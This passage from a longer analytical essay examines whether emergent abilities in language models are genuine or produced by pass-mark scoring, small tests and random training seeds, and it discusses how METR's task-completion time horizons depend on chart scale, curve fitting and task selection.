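*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the debate. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

GPT-3, for example, could add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers only at 175 billion parameters. Other examples were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and converting phonetic spelling into ordinary spelling. One test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had proposed. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of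 large language models* collected many more cases, and later researchers used the list as data.

Wei and colleagues also found that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance although two models more than twice its size had not. No single kind of task stood out, either. Arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples of emergence, but a fairly low share of the benchmark's arithmetic tasks were emergent.

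They also suspected that exact match on a long answer could hide a series of small improvements, so they re-examined six emergent tasks using loss, a continuous score that falls as the model gives the right answer more probability. On all six, loss improved among the smaller models while their accuracy was still near chance. But on the three tasks where the model writes out its answer, the loss curve also bent at the model size where accuracy rose sharply. So the smaller models had been improving in ways that accuracy didn't show, but something may still have changed at the jump.

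### Why a pass mark makes steady progress look sudden

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score produces most of these jumps. The argument rests on a short piece of probability. Suppose a task has $n$ steps and the model must get every one right. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of what happened on the others, the chance of getting two right is $p \times p$, and the chance of getting all of them right is

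$$P = p^n$$

The table applies this to a task with 50 steps.

| Success rate per step | Steps right, on average | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 49 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 49.95 | 95% |

A score that gives credit for each step rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent down the table. With a pass mark, the first model almost always fails and the last almost always succeeds. More than half of that change happens between 95 and 99 per cent accuracy per step, a gain of only two steps out of 50 on average.

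For a language model, the steps are tokens, short pieces of text such as words or digits that it writes one at a time. Its loss on a token, $\ell$, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one, so $p = e^{-\ell}$ and $P = e^{-n\ell}$. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that this loss falls smoothly as models grow, as it does for text in general. The expected number of wrong tokens, about $n(1-p)$, then also falls smoothly, but exact match stays near zero for small models and rises sharply for larger ones.

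The same formula limits how much a pass mark can explain. For $P$ to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, $n\ell$ has to fall from 2.3 to 0.105, which is a 22-fold drop in loss however many steps the task has. Adding steps delays the rise, but the loss still has to halve between four and five times while it happens. If developers halve the error rate per step every year, from 8 per cent to 4, 2 and 1, success on the 50-step task goes from 1.5 per cent to 13, 36 and 61. This looks like a jump only if someone tests just the first and last models.

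Gaps in size between the models tested therefore matter as much as the pass mark. Schaeffer and colleagues listed a shortage of large models among the causes of apparent jumps. They could query only four versions of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest.

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit sums, described in the previous section, rose from 8 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter version to 80 per cent in the 175-billion-parameter version. If errors on different digits were independent, the loss per digit must have fallen about elevenfold, however many digits the answers had. The pass mark helps explain why the smaller version looked almost useless at addition, but not why the larger one was so much more reliable on each digit. Without models of intermediate size, nobody can tell how gradually that improvement happened.

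### How a small test rounds success down to zero

A test with 100 questions cannot record a success rate between 0 and 1 per cent. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.5 per cent, like that of the first model in the table. The chance that it fails all 100 questions is $0.995^{100}$, or 61 per cent, so the evaluator will probably report that it can't do the task. With 1,000 questions, the chance that it fails them all falls to 0.7 per cent.

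A score of zero out of 100 is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, it rules out only success rates above about 3 per cent. If a task requires 50 correct steps, a model with a 3 per cent success rate gets 93 per cent of its steps right. If the next version gets 99 per cent right, it will complete 61 per cent of the tasks, and the ability will seem from the recorded scores to have appeared suddenly.

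Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, except that weak models score near the guessing rate instead of zero. One of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues re-examined had only 32 questions. On a test that short, chance alone typically shifts a score near 25 or 50 per cent by eight or nine points, enough to hide a small improvement.

### The tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation by asking GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy seemed to jump as the models grew. Performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct an answer. They then generated more questions, and every model scored above chance even on exact match. Accuracy also fell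 with answer length roughly as $p^n$ predicts.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. Of the 39 scores that BIG-bench tasks used as their preferred measure, at most 5 showed signs of emergence. Two of these, exact match and a multiple-choice score that counts only the model's top option, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand. Google's LaMDA models had jumped on some tasks under the multiple-choice score, but the jumps disappeared when they re-marked those tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the truth.

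The 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret by itself. If most BIG-bench tasks used one of those two scores, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the scores did not cause the jumps. Re-marking the same outputs with a different score is better evidence, because only the score changes.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that, among so many combinations of task, score and model family, some would show a sudden rise by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, and about 40 scores per task and 10 model families would make about 88,000 combinations, though they put the number at about a million.

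Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a cut-off. With certain cut-offs, the share of rebuilt images rose suddenly. In another experiment, networks steadily got better at recognising handwritten characters, but the improvement looked abrupt when a pass required several characters in a row to be right.

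These experiments prove that a pass mark can turn smooth progress into a jump, but they can't show how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says, more cautiously, that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have others that are truly emergent.

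### When partial credit misleads

How much a smooth curve tells us depends on the score it plots. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724. Edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to correct an answer, puts 2,724 only one edit from the right answer, although it is off by 7,000. An improving edit-distance score may therefore show that a model is learning what answers look like before it can add. Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the larger arithmetic test on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 look gentle.

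Berti and colleagues also criticise how Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-bench for emergence. The search divided the total gain across a model family by the typical gain between neighbouring models and, by their account, counted only results above 100 as emergent. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get 8.5 on this formula, so a search with that cut-off would miss a 70-point jump.

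Some scores that seem to give partial credit are close to pass marks. Wei and colleagues had tried several such scores on three tasks and found jumps on all of them, which seemed to be strong evidence that exact match wasn't causing the jumps. One was BLEU, a translation score that compares runs of one to four words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. It multiplies the results for the four lengths, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even a perfect three-word answer can get zero, because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, BLEU and a similar score called ROUGE-L-Sum both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. That weakens the earlier evidence, although Wei and colleagues had also used BLEURT, which the simulations did not cover.

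The Brier score can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose each question has four options, and each option is right equally often. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.75, though it has learned no more about the questions. A smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 could therefore happen because a model became less overconfident, without getting any better at choosing answers.

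That example comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They applied the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score. Du, Zeng and colleagues inferred from the low values that the published scores had been divided by the number of options. If they are right, only the largest model did better than random guessing, and the smooth curves are compatible with an ability that only that model had.

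Loss on the right answer has the same weakness in multiple-choice tests. Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave more probability to both the right and wrong options, and that the two probabilities diverged only near the model size where accuracy rose. A continuous score for a multiple-choice test should therefore compare the probability of the right option with those of the wrong ones, and the chart should mark the score expected from guessing.

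### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Du and colleagues trained their own models so that they could control the data and design. They trained three large models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested saved copies throughout training. They also trained 28 models with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters on less text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

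On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school math problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability given to the right option, and using the Brier score with 0.75 as the baseline for guessing. The turning point remained with both scores. This is good evidence that pass marks don't explain every jump, since a continuous score with the right baseline showed the same flat stretch. The mathematics results are weaker evidence, because Du and colleagues reported only exact match and the $p^n$ effect may explain part of the delay.

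Scores climbed gradually after the loss fell below 2.2, so this is a trend break, in the terms used earlier, rather than a jump. The flat part of the curve couldn't be used to predict when the turn would come, but a few points after it were enough to project the new slope. The 2.2 figure applies only to one set of training data and one way of splitting text into tokens, so it can't serve as a general warning level. Berti and colleagues add that other researchers have found two models with matching loss but very different abilities when the test material differed from the training data.

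*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of luck in training, which most scaling studies leave out. Training starts from random parameter values and usually goes through the data in random order, both set by a number called a seed. Because large models are so expensive, researchers usually train only one of each size, so each point on a chart of performance against size shows just one of the possible outcomes.

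Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition and counting, using 200 random seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and models that hadn't. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful models mostly grew gradually.

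Suppose failed training runs score 5 per cent and successful ones 90, and the chance of success is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 22 per cent to 39, 56 and 73. But a developer who trains one model at each size sees only scores of 5 and 90. There is a 54 per cent chance that the scores jump once from 5 to 90 and stay there, and a 39 per cent chance that a larger model does worse than a smaller one at least once.

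The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the largest loss on any token in the answer. They also appeared in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. The team randomly reset part of the models' top layers 80 times and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the half-billion-parameter copies split into a group scoring near 0 per cent and a group at or above the guessing rate of 25 per cent. The 1.5-billion-parameter copies all reached roughly the guessing rate or better. Loss on the MMLU questions also formed more than one cluster, which was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), while the distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak.

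So the jump in each run was real, but the chance of a jump changed gradually. One part of the addition result was sudden even across all seeds. Models with one or two layers never learned a general method, but some with three layers did. Three layers looks like the minimum capacity for the task, and it is well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Since the experiments used small or partly reset models, they don't show how much luck matters in training a frontier model. Few developers could check, because they would have to pay for the same training run many times.

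In the Qwen experiment, the models that scored near zero had failed to produce answers in the required format, and Zhao and colleagues think learning the format causes MMLU's jumps in general. Du and colleagues' results make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. Their reading test, RACE, used a similar multiple-choice format, but scores on it rose from the start. They attribute the difference to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know it.

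Berti and colleagues describe more evidence that jumps can be real. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web pages mixed with a small set of invented biographies. Below a certain share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, they learned quickly. A similar transition occurred as model size increased. Both transitions appeared in loss on unseen text, a score that has no pass mark.

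Berti and colleagues report that a much larger study, by Sun and Wang (2025), found no sharp transitions on any of twelve benchmarks. The study analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models, covering 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Performance changed continuously with model size, though it sometimes fell as models grew, and the gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier set and 84 billion on the harder one.

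The leaderboard result is strong evidence that no particular size unlocks these abilities for models in general. It is weaker evidence about single families, because models with different data and training would jump at different sizes, and averaging over them would hide the jumps, just as averaging over tasks of varied difficulty does. The result is therefore compatible with the findings of both Du and Zhao. It is more relevant than those findings to a government that wants to regulate models by size, since it suggests that these benchmarks provide no natural size threshold.

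The evidence that some jumps are real, and not just produced by the pass mark, is strongest for MMLU-style knowledge tests and for tasks where a model either finds a general method or doesn't. The pass mark explains much more of the jump on tasks where a long answer must be exactly right.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think that neither side can settle the debate over emergence with performance charts. They argue that emergence in physics and biology requires a simpler description of the system that explains its behaviour, so researchers should look inside a model for a mechanism behind each new ability. That is a reasonable standard for the word "emergence", but forecasters can use charts to answer the narrower question of whether earlier results gave any warning.

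### When the pass mark belongs to the job

A jump that comes from the scoring may still matter, because some work is usable only if all of it is correct. If a model prepares a company's accounts in 50 steps and a mistake at step 40 carries through to the end, the accounts are wrong. Somebody has to find the mistake before anyone can use them, even though a score for partial progress would give the model nearly 80 per cent.

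Suppose the company saves \$100 each time the model completes the job and loses \$50 on checking and repairs each time it fails. Its expected gain in dollars from each attempt is

$$100P - 50(1-P) = 150P - 50$$

The model is worth using only if it succeeds more than a third of the time, which requires a success rate of about 97.8 per cent on each of 50 independent steps. At 95 per cent per step, the company loses about \$38 a job. At 98 per cent it gains \$5, and at 99 per cent it gains \$41. A sensible manager would give none of this work to a model at 95 per cent and all of it to a model at 99 per cent. Use of the model therefore jumps even though its reliability rises gradually, and the exact-match score reflects the model's value to the manager better than the average number of correct steps does. Companies have different costs, so total use across an economy would rise more gradually.

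Many jobs have no such threshold. A model that transcribes 50 addresses may have the same success rate per step, but 49 correct addresses are worth almost as much as 50 if the recipient can tolerate one returned letter. The same is true of the accounts if an accountant can see that step 40 went wrong and take over from there. Whether a job has a threshold depends on whether one mistake spoils the rest of the work and how hard the mistake is to notice and repair.

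A model can be useful at a lower success rate when its user can easily repeat attempts and recognise a success. A 0.5 per cent success rate is useless to the company, but someone who can try 1,000 times has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. People trying to break into a computer system can sometimes do this. The relevant score for them is the chance of at least one success in the number of attempts they can make, and a small test that rounds 0.5 per cent down to zero would be falsely reassuring.

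People may also apply a threshold when they judge a system, calling it intelligent or trustworthy only once its mistakes become rare. Schaeffer and colleagues raised this possibility and knew of no study that had measured it.

### Constant failure rates and recovery from errors

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to AI agents. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a skilled person would need. One way this could arise is if a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them ruins the whole. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

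$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the half-life, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours completes a quarter of 20-hour tasks. A user who needs it to succeed 80 per cent of the time has to keep to tasks of about 3.2 hours, and one who needs 99 per cent to tasks of under nine minutes.

In this model, a job that almost always fails can become one that usually succeeds within a year, without any jump in the success rate. If the half-life doubles from 2.5 hours to 5, 10 and then 20, the success rate on a 10-hour job rises from 6 per cent to 25, 50 and then 71. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, those three doublings would take about 11 months.

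This model, like $p^n$, can include an agent that corrects its mistakes if a repaired error counts as a successful step. Suppose an agent makes an error on a share $e$ of its steps and repairs a share $r$ of those errors before they do lasting damage. Each step then succeeds with probability $1 - e(1-r)$. The table shows the result for 50 steps when $e$ is 5 per cent.

| Errors repaired | Whole task right |
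|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Half | 28% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 78% |

Recovery of this simple kind is consistent with a constant failure rate. It lowers the rate, so the half-life gets longer and the formula still works. Repairing 80 per cent of errors instead of none has the same effect as cutting the error rate from 5 per cent to 1. But recovery changes what one should measure, because a score based on first attempts at each step doesn't count repairs. If a developer taught an agent to test its own work and the repair rate jumped between two versions, the agent's usefulness would jump too, but a continuous score of this kind would misleadingly show no change.

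The assumption of a constant rate is wrong when the chance of a fatal error changes during the task. That chance would fall over time if an agent became more familiar with the project or used later tests to catch earlier mistakes. It would rise if the agent built new work on a mistake it hadn't noticed or lost track of its instructions.

Differences between tasks also break the formula, even if each task has its own constant rate. If an agent succeeds on 99.9 per cent of steps in half its tasks and 95 per cent in the other half, it completes 51 per cent of 50-step tasks. A single constant rate would then predict 26 per cent for 100-step tasks, but the agent completes 46 per cent, because its success rate on the easier half hardly falls. Fitting one half-life to such a mixture will therefore underestimate the agent's success on long tasks.

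Whether errors are independent matters just as much for written answers. If a model either knows how to carry digits or doesn't, its errors will cluster in the same sums. In the extreme case, it gets either every step right or every step wrong, so its success rate on the whole answer equals its success rate on one step, and the pass mark adds no steepness. With a 95 per cent success rate on each of 50 steps, the chance of getting all of them right can range from 8 per cent, if the errors are independent, to 95 per cent, if they always occur together. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that language models' errors are not independent, but defended the assumption as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

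Evaluators can test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, so an agent that completes 60 per cent of one-hour tasks should complete 36 per cent of similar two-hour ones. A clearly higher figure would suggest that the agent recovers from its mistakes or that the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. To distinguish between these explanations, evaluators could plant an error halfway through a task and count how often the agent still finishes correctly.

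### Reporting both kinds of score

Anyone who claims or disputes a jump should publish both a pass rate and a continuous score for the same answers, from the older models as well as the new one. They should give the number of questions with the pass rate, so that readers can tell a true zero from one that arises because the test is small. With the continuous score, they should give the score that guessing would reach. For agents, the continuous score should count steps after any repairs, and they should report how often the agent repaired its own errors. They should also disclose whether the developer trained only one model at each size.

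The two scores together narrow down what happened:

| Pass rate | Continuous score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaps | Rises smoothly | The pass mark created the leap, which still matters if the job has the same pass mark |
| Leaps | Leaps as well | The ability itself probably jumped, though more model sizes or training runs could show a gradual change |
| Stays near zero | Rises smoothly above the guessing level | The model is improving, and a leap in the pass rate may follow |

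A good report on the accounts model might read: 8 of 100 jobs completed, 95 per cent of steps correct after repairs, one training run. A manager can see from the first number that the model isn't ready. A forecaster can work out from the second that a rise to 99 per cent would mean about 61 of 100 jobs completed if errors are independent, and so expect the jump.

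## Choosing the scale: what time horizons show and hide

Unlike percentage scores, METR's time horizons have no ceiling, but the apparent size of a gain still depends on the chart's scale. The horizons curve sharply upwards on a chart marked in hours, but form a nearly straight line on a chart where each step up is a doubling. The same new model can therefore look revolutionary on the first chart and routine on the second.

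### From timed humans to a single number

METR measures a task's length by timing people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timing, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

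The tasks come from three collections. In the version METR used for most of 2026, SWAA supplied 66 small, single-step tasks that take seconds or minutes. HCAST supplied 157 longer software tasks, and RE-Bench supplied five problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives two examples from the upper end of the range. Speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes a programmer about eight hours, and repairing the control software of a four-wheeled robot takes about 30 hours.

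Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$. One way to write it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. The fraction equals one half when $t = h$, so the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

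METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply a horizon of about 12 hours and a $\beta$ of about 0.6. The formula then gives an 82 per cent chance of success on one-hour tasks and 70 per cent on three-hour tasks. Success reaches 80 per cent only on tasks shorter than about 1.2 hours. With the constant failure rate that Ord proposed, the 80 per cent threshold would be 3.9 hours, so success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer than his formula predicts.

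A mixture of easy and hard tasks of similar length would produce that gradual fall in success rates, and METR found such a mixture in GPT-5's results. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 per cent horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50 per cent chance of success on every task of that length.

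The horizon measures how long tasks take people who are new to the project, not how long a model spends on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code would need less time.

Fitting one curve to tasks that range from seconds to 30 hours can shorten a model's time horizon even when its results improve. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing those failures let the curve steepen and cross 50 per cent earlier. Barry also tried about ten other reasonable ways to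 fit the data. For recent models, these lowered the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent.

### Three versions and several doubling times

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks, and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The new version has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

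The doubling time depends on the version and on which models start the trend:

| Trend starts in | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top right figure uses the old estimates for the earliest models, which METR didn't retest. In the second row, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth, although the models were the same or nearly so. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

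The starting date matters even more, because the trend since 2024 is much steeper than the long-run one. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, and one of 89 days means about 17 times. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

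By then the best models were passing many of the hardest tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that getting two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on one task, since many would have to quit their jobs.

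METR's update of 20 November 2026 extended the range anyway. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that test judgement. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. Their doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days in the table, but this doesn't show that progress slowed, because the tasks and models differ.

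### One upgrade as a leap and as a small step

Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 and raised the time horizon from 293 minutes to 719. That gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. Measured in doublings, however, the upgrade accounts for 1.3 of the 14.4 doublings between Opus 4.6 and GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019.

| Scale | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Last upgrade's share of progress since GPT-2 |
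|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 293 | 719 | 59% |
| Doublings since GPT-2 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 9% |

The AI Impacts formula gives equally different answers on the two scales. A straight line in minutes from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 rises by about 43 minutes a year, so the upgrade to Opus 4.6 equals almost ten years of progress. On the doubling scale, Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of the trend that doubles every 196 days, three months ahead of the 131-day one and less than six weeks ahead of the 89-day one.

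The straight line in minutes is a poor way to pick out unusual releases, because it makes one major release after another look like a leap. By that measure, GPT-5's gain over OpenAI's o3 would count as almost five years of progress in four months. METR also found that an exponential fits the history much better. On the doubling scale, Opus 4.6 was ahead of trend, but by months at most.

A user might prefer a third scale, the chance of success on a particular job. If both models had a $\beta$ of 0.6, their success rates on eight-hour tasks would be about 43 and 56 per cent, a useful improvement that few managers would call revolutionary.

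None of these figures accounts for the large uncertainty in the two horizon estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the Opus 4.5 figure were exactly right, the upgrade could have been anything from about a tenth of a doubling to nearly four doublings. The upper limit is so high because when a model passes many of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of where it would start to fail. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an early estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

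Thomas Kwa, one of the method's designers, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate ranges suggest, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. He still saw little point in caring whether a model was 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best.

Much of the upgrade came from a handful of tasks. When Barry left out the 34 tasks with public descriptions, the Opus 4.6 horizon fell by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 per cent. If the same was true of Opus 4.5, the upgrade was between 0.4 and 0.7 doublings instead of 1.3. The difference came almost entirely from four RE-Bench tasks, where the success rate rose from between 0 and 50 per cent to between 86 and 100 per cent.

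When tasks are public, a developer may have trained on them. *How to game the METR plot* had warned that only 14 tasks lay in the one-to-four-hour range that decided the 2025 results, and that their topics were public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The model also does well on other optimisation problems. The gain on those four tasks therefore looks real, but it is a gain in one kind of work. It moved the horizon so much because the suite has few long tasks of other kinds.

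Cotra's forecasts show how easily a noisy result can mislead. In January 2026, before she joined METR, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, within a fifth of a doubling of her January median, though it was measured on different tasks.

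### Whether capability has a scale at all

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that neither chart shows how much AI has improved, because nobody has an interval scale of AI capability. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers always represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is one, because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 70 to 80. Without such a scale, we can say that a model is better than its predecessor, but not whether that improvement was larger than the one before it.

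Test scores can rank two models, but they don't provide a scale for measuring the gap between them. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that she is 50 per cent better. Lewis describes one link from the score to the skill the test measures, and another from that skill to what people actually care about. Fairly loose links are enough to preserve the order of two models, but preserving the size of the gap would require each link to be almost as exact as a law of nature.

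Lewis argues that measuring the horizon in hours doesn't avoid this problem, even though time has a true zero and two hours is twice one hour, because the logarithm of the horizon is close to a relabelled total score. METR's curve has the same form as a standard model in item response theory, which estimates test takers' ability and question difficulty together. When every test taker attempts every question, that method usually ranks and spaces them much as a count of correct answers would. Lewis plotted METR's data and found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on the whole suite.

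The suite's design would produce roughly that figure. From one second to 30 hours is 16.7 doublings, so if METR had spread its tasks evenly across them, each doubling would contain 6 per cent of the tasks. A model whose time horizon doubled would then gain about six percentage points. On this view, the exponential chart and a chart of steadily rising test scores show the same progress on different scales.

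The relabelling still depends on a fact about the world. METR timed the humans separately, and nothing forced models to fail more often on the tasks that took people longer. Lewis accepts this and suggests a reason for it, which is that difficulty may grow with the logarithm of human time:

$$\text{human time} \approx 10^{\,\text{difficulty} - \text{ability}}$$

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs for a task by ten, and a more able person needs a constant fraction of that time. A pupil who knows the multiplication table answers in a second, one who has to work it out takes much longer, and a doctoral exam question might take the first pupil weeks. If this pattern holds, a model whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon because of how human times rise with difficulty.

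The evidence for this is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that difficulty itself comes in equal units. Studies of how long people take on tests find that the times spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that differences in ability act as multipliers. The times of METR's contractors vary in a similar way. METR's own engineers worked about ten times as fast as the contractors on tasks taken from METR's code, so it is hard to say that a task has one true length. But the engineers' familiarity with the code could explain that gap without any difference in ability.

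Lewis also argues that treating hours as capability gives strange results. Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance over Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 was over having no AI. He admits the example is slightly unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above trend and the estimate of its horizon is very uncertain. On the 80 per cent horizon, the upgrade added only about 40 per cent as many hours as all progress up to Opus 4.5. But any long run of doublings would produce the same oddity, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones together.

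### The case for taking hours at face value

Hours still matter because employers pay for them. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, a task at the Opus 4.5 horizon costs about $240 in human labour and one at the Opus 4.6 horizon costs about $600. A scale that puts those two figures 9 per cent apart would mislead someone who wants to know how large a piece of paid work a model can take over. Lewis grants that the horizon is more naturally read as a measure of economic usefulness than of intelligence.

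The size of the largest job a model can manage doesn't by itself show how valuable its work is. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a model with a one-hour horizon could attempt them one at a time. If a company's work divides into one-hour pieces, extending the horizon from five hours to 12 adds little except reliability. But for a long debugging job in which each repair reveals the next fault, the longer horizon may decide whether the model is useful at all.

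Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double automation. A model that needs human help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so helping it takes longer each time. Pay may also be a worse guide to difficulty than one would expect. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa doesn't know why.

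Hours are therefore a reasonable unit for the labor that one indivisible piece of work takes, but a bad one for deciding whether a new model broke the trend, because the trend is a straight line only when measured in doublings. Neither hours nor doublings can measure how much more capable a model has become in general, and on that point Lewis's objection seems right.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

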